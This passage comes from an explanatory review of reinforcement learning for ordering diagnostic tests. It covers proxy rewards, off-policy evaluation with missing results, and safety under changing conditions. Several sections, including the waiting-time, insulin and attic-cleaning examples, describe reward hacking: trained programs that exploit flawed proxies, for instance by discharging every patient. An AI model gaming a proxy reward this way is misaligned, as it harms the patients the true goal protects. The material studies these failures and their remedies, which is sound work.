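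Zhan and colleagues' reward encourages extra testing even when the diagnosis is already clear. If a case has four image records and the first is enough to establish the diagnosis, stopping there earns 0.55, and obtaining the other three reports earns another 0.45. Reading the extra images harms nobody in a published case, where they already exist, but a hospital that used the same rule to order new scans would expose patients to unnecessary radiation and delay.

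Defenders of process rewards can reply that final-answer rewards can lead models to ask too few questions, as the one-question models show, and that finding more emergencies justifies a few needless questions. They are often right about questions, but whether extra biopsies or CT scans are justified depends on the patient, so a single bonus for information cannot be right for both questions and procedures.

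Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding questions for their effect on the decision instead of their effect on uncertainty. One way is to compare the expected cost of the best action before a test with the average expected cost after it:

$$\text{credit}(q) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a) \mid x] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a) \mid x, o]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is what the model knows so far, $o$ is the possible result of test $q$, and $C(a)$ is the cost of action $a$. The credit is zero if the same action would be best whatever the result. It is averaged over the possible results, so an alarming result does not reduce it. Like greedy selection, it accounts for only the next test. It also requires a cost for every wrong action, so the designer still has to decide how bad it is to miss an emergency.

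## Whether the written cost stands for what matters

Prices, limits and rewards for useful tests all depend on quantities that a hospital can measure. More training lowers the measured cost, but it helps patients only if the real harm falls too. Measured cost and real harm may be correlated across doctors' current decisions and still diverge once a program searches for the lowest measured cost.

### How a good proxy fails under training

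Suppose an emergency department wants to reduce the harm from late diagnosis and uses waiting time as the proxy cost. The table gives invented figures for three ways of handling similar patients with chest pain.

| What the doctor does | Share of patients now | Wait | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work-up | 49.95% | 2 hours | 1 |
| Slow work-up | 49.95% | 5 hours | 3 |
| Sends the patient home before any result | 0.1% | 0 hours | 12 |

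A program trained only to shorten the wait would send everyone home at once. The average wait would fall from its present 3.5 hours to zero, and the average harm would rise from 2.0 units to 12. A designer who checked waiting time against past cases would still have good reason to trust it, because longer waits usually go with more harm. The correlation between them is 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

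The problem is hard to detect from the correlation, which mostly reflects the actions doctors take often, because they send only one patient in 1,000 home without a result. Training favours the action with the lowest proxy cost, however rarely doctors choose it. A little training on this proxy could still help, since a program that had learned only to prefer the fast work-up would halve the harm.

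### Spending as a stand-in for need

The best-known example from health care is a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American hospitals and insurers were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

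The researchers compared the algorithm's scores, which predicted cost, with the health records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

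Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, the researchers changed it to predict a measure that combined spending and health instead of spending alone. This reduced the bias, measured as the extra chronic conditions that Black patients had at the same score, by 84%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, cite this study as evidence that reward hacking causes real-world harm. The study differs from the waiting-time example because the algorithm only made predictions and did not search for ways to cut spending. The proxy was already failing one group in ordinary practice, but spending matched illness well overall, which hid the failure. A hospital that checks a proxy only on average across all patients could make the same mistake before any reinforcement learning begins.

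### Money and health in a simulated patient

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of what happens when programs get better at optimising a flawed reward. They trained neural networks of different sizes on nine proxy rewards they had written for tasks in traffic control, pandemic policy, a video game and insulin dosing. With five of the nine, larger networks tended to score better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed of the traffic but left the car's passengers stranded.

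Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws by type. Four proxies included the right goals but gave them the wrong weights. Larger networks did worse on the true goal with only one of these, although longer training also did harm with another. Four proxies used the wrong measure of a goal, such as speed in place of journey time, and three of these failed. The last measured the right thing in too small an area, and it failed too. Nine hand-made examples cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that a hospital deciding how heavily to penalize a missed case should worry at least as much about how it counts missed cases.

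The insulin task is the closest to medicine, but it concerns treatment, not diagnosis. The program reads the glucose level of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. In Pan and colleagues' version, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk from abnormal glucose levels, and the true reward was the patient's expected bill. Larger networks reduced the risk further, but the extra insulin they used cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units.

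Most doctors would say the larger networks had done better. Pan and colleagues were thinking of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, but in their true reward a dangerous episode counts only as a hospital bill. Later studies instead used money as the proxy and health as the true reward. Running the simulator can't show which version is right, because the researchers choose the true reward before training starts. A hospital has to make the same choice, and its patients may disagree about it.

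### When two costs can never conflict

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a simplified cost is always safe to optimise. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if one policy does better than another under the proxy but worse under the true reward. In the invented example below, the proxy is the total number of errors, and the true cost counts one missed case as much as 20 false alarms.

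| Policy | Missed per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 | Total errors | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 80 | 650 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 110 | 300 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 130 | 890 |

Moving from policy B to policy A reduces the number of errors but more than doubles the true cost, so the pair of costs is hackable. If A and C were the only policies, the pair of costs would be unhackable, because A is better than C on both.

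Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average cost is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two costs differ even slightly in how many false alarms they count as equal to a missed case, some small trade between the two errors will lower one cost and raise the other, and random policies allow trades of any size.

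One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worse for the owner. This is no longer true if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a one-in-ten chance each day, scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen every day, but gives the owner a tenth as much cleaning on average. Training under a limit on missed cases often needs random policies of this kind.

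The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not account for how much harm the conflict does. In the earlier example, a hospital could discharge, test or treat everyone. Discharging everyone costs less than treating everyone at a price of 30 units per missed case, but more at 250 units. The two prices are therefore a hackable pair, yet testing everyone is the best policy at both, so a hospital that used one price when the other was correct would lose nothing. A designer needs to know how far the true outcome can fall, and from what baseline.

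### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with one that people already trust, such as current practice. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the trusted policy. Reward hacking occurs if training on that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the trusted one.

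Their remedy is to penalise the program for departing from what the trusted policy does:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

$J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. The occupancy $\mu_\pi$ is how often $\pi$ reaches each state and takes each action there, and $\mu_0$ is the same quantity for the trusted policy. The distance between them, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_0$ under $\mu_\pi$, minus 1. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

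In the waiting-time example, a policy of sending everyone home does so 1,000 times as often as doctors do. The distance is 999, and the penalty is equivalent to 17.6 hours of waiting, far more than the 3.5 hours saved. A policy of giving everyone the fast work-up chooses it only twice as often as doctors do. The penalty is about 0.6 hours, less than the 1.5 hours saved, so the program would make this change.

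The penalty comes from a theorem that gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward and $\pi_0$ is the trusted policy. For the fast work-up, the theorem guarantees that harm falls by at least 0.70 units, and it falls by 1.01.

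Even so, the policy with the best penalised score in this example gives the fast work-up to almost every patient, but not all. It sends about 0.56% of patients home without a result, more than five times the present rate, because a small increase in a rare action adds almost nothing to the penalty. The average harm is still only 1.06 units, about half its present level. A hospital that never wants to send patients home without a result would do better to forbid discharge until the result arrives, as Zhao recommends for hard clinical exclusions.

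Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the insulin simulator with money as the proxy and health as the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Money alone | −599.0 |
| Money, staying close in the choice of each dose | −74.8 |
| Money, staying close in the states reached and the doses given | −47.6 |
| Health itself | −43.4 |

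Training on money alone made the health score eight times as bad as under the trusted policy. The full method achieved about 86% of the improvement that training directly on health would have produced, even though the program was still given only the financial score.

Penalizing each dose for differing from the reference policy's dose did not help, because giving slightly less insulin every few minutes eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Developers usually use this weaker kind of penalty when they train language models on human feedback. The choice of penalty probably matters less for diagnosis, where a work-up may involve ten decisions instead of thousands. But a single unusual decision, such as an early discharge, can be enough to harm the patient.

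The method has two practical limits. Setting the penalty requires knowing how well the written reward correlates with the true reward, which nobody can calculate without measuring the true reward. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties and reported the one with the best true reward, which a hospital could not do. The method also rules out anything the trusted policy never does, because the penalty for it is infinite. A program trained this way could learn to order existing tests more sensibly but could not discover a work-up that no doctor uses.

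### Correcting the cost from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for correcting the proxy itself. The method keeps the designer's reward $\tilde R$ and adds a learned correction $g$. In each round, it trains a policy on the current $\tilde R + g$ and shows people pairs of records, one from that policy and one from a reference policy. People say which record they prefer, and the method adjusts $g$ to fit their answers.

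The adjustment changes the original reward as little as possible when that reward already ranks a pair of records correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method favors lowering the worse record's score over raising the better one's, because raising scores might teach the program to copy the reference policy, including its mistakes.

On the insulin task, the repaired reward led to better health scores than any rival method tested, including those based on Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The reference policy was weak, copied from a few demonstrations by an automatic insulin controller. But when the researchers trained new policies on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, the health score got worse. They suggest training for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible, but the repaired reward still has flaws that longer training can exploit.

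No clinician took part in the experiment. A computer generated the preferences from the true health score, with some random errors, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a known goal from preferences based on it. Each round on the insulin task used 1,521 comparisons between pairs of records, each covering almost a week. At one minute per comparison, a doctor would need about 25 hours per round.

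Missed disease would be harder to correct this way because it is rare. Suppose that a policy misses one patient in 200 and doctors review 39 of its work-ups, the number of records per policy in the insulin task. There is only an 18% chance that any of the 39 contains a missed case. Doctors comparing work-ups would quickly notice a policy that orders absurd tests, but could easily overlook one that occasionally sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. Designers could include more missed cases among the records, but they would need to know which cases those were.

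### Training for the worst plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, leave the proxy as it is and assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to it. Their program looks for the policy that does best under the worst of these functions. After rescaling the proxy so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, this means maximising

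$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]^2}$$

The formula resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' but subtracts the squared gain in proxy reward from the distance. Part of any departure from the trusted policy shows up as a better proxy score, and the designer knows how that part relates to the true reward, so only the rest can hide unexpected harm. In the waiting-time example, the subtraction raises the guaranteed benefit of the fast work-up from 0.70 units to 0.93, closer to the actual 1.01.

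The table shows their results for insulin. The worst-case score is measured in standard deviations and compares each policy with the trusted one.

| Method | Health score (thousands) | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −79.7 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −49.7 | −27.54 |
| The same, with a better estimate of distance | −48.3 | −8.79 |
| Worst-case training | −48.2 | −1.71 |

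Worst-case training barely improved the actual health measure over the earlier method once both had a good estimate of the distance. Its advantage is protection in case the true goal is something else. Nearly three quarters of the worst-case improvement came from estimating the distance better, which only requires training the network that compares the two policies for longer. All three trained policies have negative worst-case scores, so none is guaranteed to do at least as well as the trusted policy.

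These guarantees depend on the assumed correlation, which was 0.9 for insulin. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. This may make the result look better than it is, because a higher assumed correlation usually rules out more of the harmful goals. In the traffic task, the same policy's worst case was ten times as bad at an assumed correlation of 0.1 as at 0.3. Liu and colleagues also warn that the network estimating the distance may miss rare events. For insulin, it found no states or doses outside the trusted policy's experience, and they suspect it may have missed some. This is a serious weakness in diagnosis, where the worst outcomes are rare.

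### Stand-ins in diagnosis

Diagnostic systems have their own proxies, and several of them tend to increase the number of missed cases.

Designers such as Nori and colleagues use the billing price of a test to represent its burden on the patient, but the two can differ widely. When the price exceeds the real burden, a program that measures burden only by price will order the test too rarely and miss disease that the test would have found. Magnetic resonance imaging, for example, is expensive but involves no radiation. A CT scan may be cheaper but exposes the patient to radiation, so the same program may order it too often. It would then miss fewer cases but cause harm that its cost function leaves out.

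A recorded diagnosis does not always match the patient's true condition. If a hospital sends a patient home with an undetected infarction and he dies elsewhere or recovers without returning, its records may list him as healthy. Suppose that only 40% of missed cases reach the record. In the earlier worked example, testing everyone is the best policy when the true penalty is 50 units per missed case. The program would count only 20 units per missed case on average, just below the 21 at which testing becomes worthwhile, so it would discharge everyone and miss 100 patients in every 1,000 instead of 10. A program that learns from false diagnoses in the records will instead raise more false alarms and may miss fewer cases.

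Overall accuracy counts every error equally, so it can favour a program that finds no disease, as it did for low ferritin. In the worked example, discharging everyone is 90% accurate and testing everyone is 81%. A program trained to maximise accuracy would discharge everyone, even if the test were free, and miss ten times as many patients as testing everyone would.

Flaws like these can reinforce each other. If only 40% of missed cases reach the record and the list price of the test is also twice its real burden, the program will not start testing until a missed case truly costs about 81 units, instead of 21. Hospitals know the price of a test on the day they order it, but may learn of a missed disease much later or not at all, so errors that lead to too little testing are likely to be common. Some proxies have the opposite effect, such as a reward for matching the tests that doctors ordered.

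### Compared with the costs doctors already use

People who favour an explicit cost function can reply that doctors already respond to proxies, such as waiting-time targets, the fear of being sued and the number of free beds. British emergency departments differed so widely in how many low-risk patients they discharged that doctors in some of them were probably making trade-offs they would not defend if they saw them written down. A rough cost function that everyone can inspect may well work better than current practice.

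Obermeyer's study supports this reply. The researchers could identify the fault because the algorithm had one stated target, and they could correct much of it by changing that target. Finding and correcting the same bias in the judgement of hundreds of doctors would be much harder.

Doctors follow their targets less strictly than a trained program follows its cost function. A doctor with a waiting-time target will usually still keep a grey, sweating patient for tests because she knows what the target is for, whereas the program has only the cost function. A rough cost function could therefore improve on current practice when a program follows it loosely, but do worse than current practice when training minimizes it as far as possible.

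To find out whether the written cost stands for what matters, researchers would have to measure real harm separately from the cost used in training. For chest pain, they could follow every patient for 30 days, including those sent home, and use national death and hospital records to avoid missing outcomes in patients who did not return to the same hospital. They would compare current practice with policies trained for different lengths of time on the same cost. If deaths and infarctions kept falling as the trained cost fell, the cost would be a good enough proxy at that level of training. If deaths and infarctions began to rise while the trained cost was still falling, the hospital should stop training before that rise or correct the cost. Researchers would also have to report results separately for each group of patients, since a good average can hide harm to one group.

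Such a study would need roughly 40,000 discharged patients under each policy. In the British data, 0.46% of low-risk patients died or had an infarction within 30 days, and a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.6%. Simulations and old records are much cheaper, but the insulin researchers could compare the proxy with the true reward only because they had written both, and Wu and Rus scored their system for abdominal pain against recorded diagnoses.

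## What hospital records can show about a testing policy

Recorded diagnoses depend partly on which tests doctors chose to order, so they are unreliable for evaluating a policy that would order different ones. Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor finds a normal troponin level, diagnoses a muscle strain and sends her home. When researchers replay her case with a new policy, the policy selects a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Nobody ordered that scan, so her record has no result for it.

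The record also doesn't show whether she had a clot, because the hospital may never learn of a missed diagnosis. A researcher who trusts the record would count the doctor as right and the scan as a waste of money. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under a different one. This case involves two of its problems, a missing test result and a doubtful diagnosis.

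### How selective testing distorts the trade-off

The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients with similar symptoms. The scan is always right, and doctors rely mainly on a patient's pulse to decide whom to scan.

| Pulse | Patients | Patients with a clot | Patients scanned | Clots found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 40 | 180 | 36 |
| Normal | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 220 | 37 |

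If researchers treat everyone without a scan as healthy, they leave out the 23 clots that doctors missed. A policy of scanning only patients with a fast pulse would then appear to miss 1 of 37 clots, when it really misses 20 of 60. The researchers would also conclude that scanning the other 780 patients would find nothing, although it would find 23 clots, or one for every 34 scans.

Leaving out the unscanned patients causes the opposite error. Doctors found clots in 17% of the patients they scanned. Applying that rate to the 780 unscanned patients gives an estimate of about 131 more with clots. The true number is only 23 because the doctors had already scanned most of the high-risk patients.

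Medical statisticians have long studied this problem as verification bias, and machine-learning researchers call it selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, describes how it can reverse the apparent meaning of a finding. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram and 30 of them are having a heart attack. Doctors order the definitive test only for the 60 who look grey and sweaty, and 24 of those are having a heart attack. Another 200 patients have a slightly abnormal electrocardiogram. Doctors test all of them and find 40 heart attacks. Among tested patients, the risk is 40% with a normal electrocardiogram and 20% with an abnormal one, although the risk for all patients with a normal electrocardiogram is only 3%. A model that learns only from tested patients and has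 no data on who looked grey and sweaty would assign a higher risk to the normal result.

Researchers often label untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many sepsis models define the disease by laboratory tests, so untested patients automatically count as negative. Researchers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to untested ones. The labeling can do more harm when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. The model may then underestimate the less-tested group's risk and recommend fewer tests for its members, which produces records that appear to confirm the estimate.

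Chang and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same range of symptoms and the same risk for any given symptoms, undertesting one group does not make a model rank that group's patients less accurately than the other's. A gap in accuracy can appear when either condition fails. Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. Even without a gap, the model may underestimate the risk for both groups.

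Following up untested patients gives a partial check on predictions about them. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023), a study of cancer risk, examined its predictions for untested people who later attended a follow-up visit. But people who return may differ from those who don't.

### When old records can answer the question

von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings*, work out what has to be true before researchers can estimate a new policy's costs from past records. They draw the work-up as a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing influences another. Arrows lead from the patient's true condition to the test results, from the results so far to the next order, and from all the results to the diagnosis. Evaluating a new policy means replacing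 the doctor's rule for ordering tests with the policy's rule and leaving everything else unchanged.

Two other possible arrows make this harder. One leads from the patient's hidden condition to the doctor's order, since a doctor may order a scan because the patient looks ill but not record that reason. The assumption that doctors order tests only for reasons in the record is called "no unobserved confounding". The other leads from a test to the patient's later condition, since an invasive scan of the heart's arteries, for example, can cause bleeding. The assumption that tests leave the patient unchanged is called "no direct effect".

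| Hidden reasons for ordering | Tests affect the patient | What researchers can do | Past records they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Reweight or model past sequences of decisions | Every sequence of tests the new policy might choose |
| Some kinds | No | Estimate the missing results, then run the policy on the completed records | Patients of every kind who had every test |
| No | No | Run the policy on the results that exist and correct for the gaps | For each sequence, patients who had at least those tests |
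| Yes | Yes | Nothing reliable from these records alone | – |

The last column describes positivity, the requirement that doctors sometimes ordered the relevant tests. If they never scan patients with a normal pulse, adding more records will not show what those scans would find. Positivity often fails in medicine because doctors tend to follow similar routines. The method also assumes that results are accurate, patients accept the tests, and one patient's tests do not delay another's. The last assumption is doubtful in a crowded emergency department.

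For missed disease, the most important assumption von Kleist and colleagues make is that the record always contains the true diagnosis. They therefore address the missing scan in the opening case, but not the possibility that the woman had a clot nobody found.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) tested ways to evaluate a policy when some outcomes are missing. It used the records of 13,943 patients with sepsis and hid 20% to 80% of the outcomes, with the chance of hiding each one depending on the outcome itself. Existing methods made larger errors as more outcomes were hidden, while the new method stayed close to the estimate from the complete records. However, the study evaluated treatments, not test ordering, and the researchers chose how outcomes went missing, so a hospital would have to justify its own explanation for its missing outcomes. *Off-Policy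 Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) acknowledges that such explanations are hard to justify and often require knowledge of the particular setting.

### Making a few patients stand for many

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. Each patient who had a test stands in for similar patients who did not, and counts for more if doctors rarely order the test for patients of that kind. In the example, doctors scan 90% of patients with a fast pulse, so each scanned patient counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 patients. They scan only 5% of patients with a normal pulse, so each of those counts as 20. The estimated number of clots among all 1,000 patients is

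$$\frac{36}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.05} = 40 + 20 = 60$$

This estimate matches the true number, but it depends heavily on chance. The part that covers the 800 patients with a normal pulse is based on one clot found in 40 scans. If those scans had found two clots, the estimate would have been 80, and if they had found none, it would have been 40. The 220 weighted scans have an effective sample size of about 62, meaning the estimate is only about as precise as one from 62 equally weighted scans.

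Weighting also fails if doctors order tests for reasons that aren't in the records. Suppose they chose those 40 patients because they looked unwell, and 10 of the 40 had a clot. The formula would estimate 240 clots, four times the true number. Nobody could detect the error from the records, because the records would look the same if a quarter of all patients with a normal pulse had clots.

For a whole work-up, the weights multiply:

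$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

$C_i$ is the cost of patient $i$'s work-up. Each fraction is the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice $a_{i,t}$, given the history $h_{i,t}$, divided by the probability that a doctor would. If the new policy always makes one particular choice at each of ten steps, and doctors make that choice half the time, only about one record in 1,024 matches the policy at every step. The other records get zero weight, and the matching one gets a weight of 1,024.

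von Kleist and colleagues reduce this waste with a method they call semi-offline reinforcement learning. If tests do not affect the patient, a record with both a troponin result and a scan can also show what would happen under a policy that stops after troponin, because the program can ignore the scan. In a related problem that combined testing with treatment, Caniglia and colleagues found that reusing records in this way made the data go 50 times as far. The advantage disappears for a policy that orders every test, because only complete records can show how it would perform.

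A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), adapts the method to tests whose results stay the same over time. The record then doesn't need to show the order of testing, which helps when the data list only which tests a patient had. This version would not suit repeated troponin tests, because troponin levels can change between tests.

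Imputation fills in the missing results instead of reweighting the patients. Filling every gap with the average works poorly. If nine patients in ten have a troponin level of 3 and the tenth has 200, the average is 22.7, which is not close to anyone's level. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, so some completed records contain the high result. Doubly robust methods combine weights with a model of future costs, and give the right answer with enough data if either part is correct. They still can't correct for hidden reasons that affect both parts.

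The researchers tested these estimators on artificial data in which they knew the true costs. When all the assumptions held, the weighted and combined estimates came close to the truth. Average-filling and using only complete records gave biased estimates, as did blocking, which prevents the policy from ordering any test missing from the record and makes it take another action. Researchers had previously used both average-filling and blocking to report how well their policies worked. In another experiment, only 7 records in 100,000 were complete, and none of the weighting methods could accurately evaluate a policy that orders every test. Adding hidden reasons for ordering tests made the estimates only slightly worse in one experiment, but the researchers caution that the effect may be larger with real patients.

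### What a program learns from incomplete records

Missing results can also affect training by making a good first test look useless, as *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows. In a medical version of the paper's example, a cheap blood test shows whether to scan the heart or the lungs, and the right scan then always gives the correct diagnosis. A different test costs as much as the blood test and scan together but is correct only 75% of the time, so the best policy is to start with the blood test.

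Now suppose that the right scan is missing from a share $p$ of the training records, purely by chance. Without it, the program can only guess between two diagnoses, so starting with the blood test appears to give an accuracy of

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}$$

If 60% of the scans are missing, this figure is 70%, and the program chooses the 75% test instead. More records with the same rate of missing scans would not correct the error. The error affects planning ahead, which is the main reason to use reinforcement learning, but not the apparent value of a single test followed immediately by a diagnosis.

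One remedy is to learn only from complete records, but these become scarce as the number of tests grows. With ten tests, each independently missing 60% of the time, about one record in 9,500 is complete. Another remedy is to train a generative model to fill in the missing results. If the policy can order at most two tests, this approach depends on records that contain particular pairs of tests, and 16% of records contain any given pair.

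Rezvan and colleagues also tried six methods on eight data sets and hid up to 70% of the measurements. With 70% hidden, average scores fell by between 0.002 and 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reinforcement-learning method lost the most. Filling in the gaps often recovered part of the loss but sometimes lowered scores further, possibly because the missing measurements had mostly been noise. These tests were easier than the problem a hospital faces, because the researchers trained the program that makes the final prediction before hiding any measurements and tested every policy on patients with complete data.

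### Three ways around a missing result

When a policy requests a test that is missing from a patient's record, researchers can return "no recorded result", as Wu and Rus did for abdominal pain. This avoids inventing data and allows a fair comparison of rules for when to stop testing, given the results that doctors happened to collect. However, it cannot show the value of tests that doctors did not order, and it favours policies that resemble current practice. The presence of a result can also be a clue. A recorded troponin level, whatever its value, means that a doctor suspected heart trouble. A policy that learns to rely on this clue will lose it when the policy itself decides who has the test.

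A model can instead generate the missing result, as in the simulator that trained DiagAgent and the gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark. This lets the policy train on complete work-ups. How realistic the generated results are depends on the model's information about patients who did not have the test. In the clot example, a model that ignored the pulse would report clots in about 17% of the unscanned patients, when the true share is 3%. A model that used the pulse would be much more accurate, unless doctors chose whom to scan for reasons missing from the records. Clinicians can check whether a generated result is plausible, but a plausible result may still be wrong for that patient.

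Fully simulated patients, such as those of Murphy and Saenz, have no missing results or doubtful diagnoses, so they are well suited to finding faults in a training method. But they cannot show how often a policy would miss disease in real patients, because the researchers chose how common each disease is and how clearly the tests reveal it.

Collecting better records would often be more useful than finding a better way to work around gaps in existing ones. If the hospital scanned a random 400 of the 800 patients with a normal pulse, it would expect to find about 10 clots instead of 1, and doctors' unrecorded reasons for ordering scans would no longer affect the results for that group. Ordering tests at random is easier to defend for an extra blood test than for a CT scan.

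### From old records to a trial

Zhao arranges the evidence for medical reinforcement learning as a six-rung ladder. The last column below applies each rung to a policy for scanning the lungs.

| Rung | Question | For the scanning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model fit the clinical decision? | Agreement on the harm of a missed clot and of a needless scan |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Enough scans of each kind of patient, ordered for recorded reasons |
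| Estimation | Would average outcomes improve? | Several estimates, each with its margin of error |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests with other hospitals, groups and costs |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Use with new patients, including the scans it requests |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Continued checks on scans, missed clots and deaths |

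Several estimates can agree and still be wrong, since they can all rest on the same false assumption. Zhao recommends also reporting the effective sample size and the share of the policy's decisions that past data do not reliably support. In the clot example, a policy of scanning everyone would have a small effective sample size and a large share of unsupported decisions.

The prospective stage can begin with silent deployment, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but staff do not see them. This can reveal late results, missing data and impractical requests. It can't show what a recommended scan would have found if clinicians didn't order it. Researchers get those results only when clinicians start ordering the scans, first with limited use of the program's advice and then in a controlled trial.

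Zhao describes medical reinforcement learning as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence" and does not assign diagnostic systems to a rung. Yu and colleagues evaluated their policies on past records, as did Wu and Rus, while Murphy and Saenz and the team of Qiu and colleagues both used simulators. None of these studies let a learned policy order tests for real patients, so all belong below the prospective rung. Microsoft's planned study in Boston would not change this, because the company's diagnostic system did not learn its testing policy by reinforcement learning.

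A trial tests the policy together with the people who use it. If doctors reject half of the scans it recommends, the trial measures the effect of the scans they accept and of any delay caused by considering the others. Researchers therefore need to record when and why doctors overrule the policy.

Evaluating a testing policy also requires measuring what happens to patients. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports on a study in Nairobi, where clinic staff used an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes, and asks whether patients benefited. The same question applies to a learned policy for ordering tests, although this tool is not one.

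The number of clots found would be a misleading outcome for a trial of the scanning policy. In the example, scanning everyone would find 60 clots per 1,000 patients and usual care would find 37, but some of the extra clots might have dissolved without treatment. The trial would have to compare deaths and serious complications in the two groups, including bleeding from the drugs that treat clots.

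## Whether a learned policy stays safe when conditions change

A successful trial shows only that a policy worked with one set of patients, tests and staff. The hospital will keep using the policy after those have changed, and other hospitals may copy it. Missed cases can rise if the disease becomes more common, a test detects it less well, the program receives different results, or the costs of testing and treatment change.

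### How each change affects missed cases

In the worked example where 10% of patients are ill, testing everyone misses 10 patients in every 1,000 and costs 2.9 units per patient. Suppose researchers train the program at a clinic where only 2% are ill. Testing everyone there would cost 2.18 units per patient and discharging everyone would cost 2.0, so the program correctly learns to discharge without testing. If a hospital where 10% are ill then installs the program, it will miss 100 patients in every 1,000, at a cost of 10 units per patient. Because the program orders no tests, the hospital gets no results showing that the disease is five times as common as at the clinic. It would find out only from patients who came back sicker or turned up elsewhere.

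The opposite move does little harm. A program trained where 10% of patients are ill would test everyone at the clinic where 2% are ill, which costs 0.18 units more per patient than necessary. With these costs, testing is the best policy whenever between about 2.2% and 21% of patients are ill.

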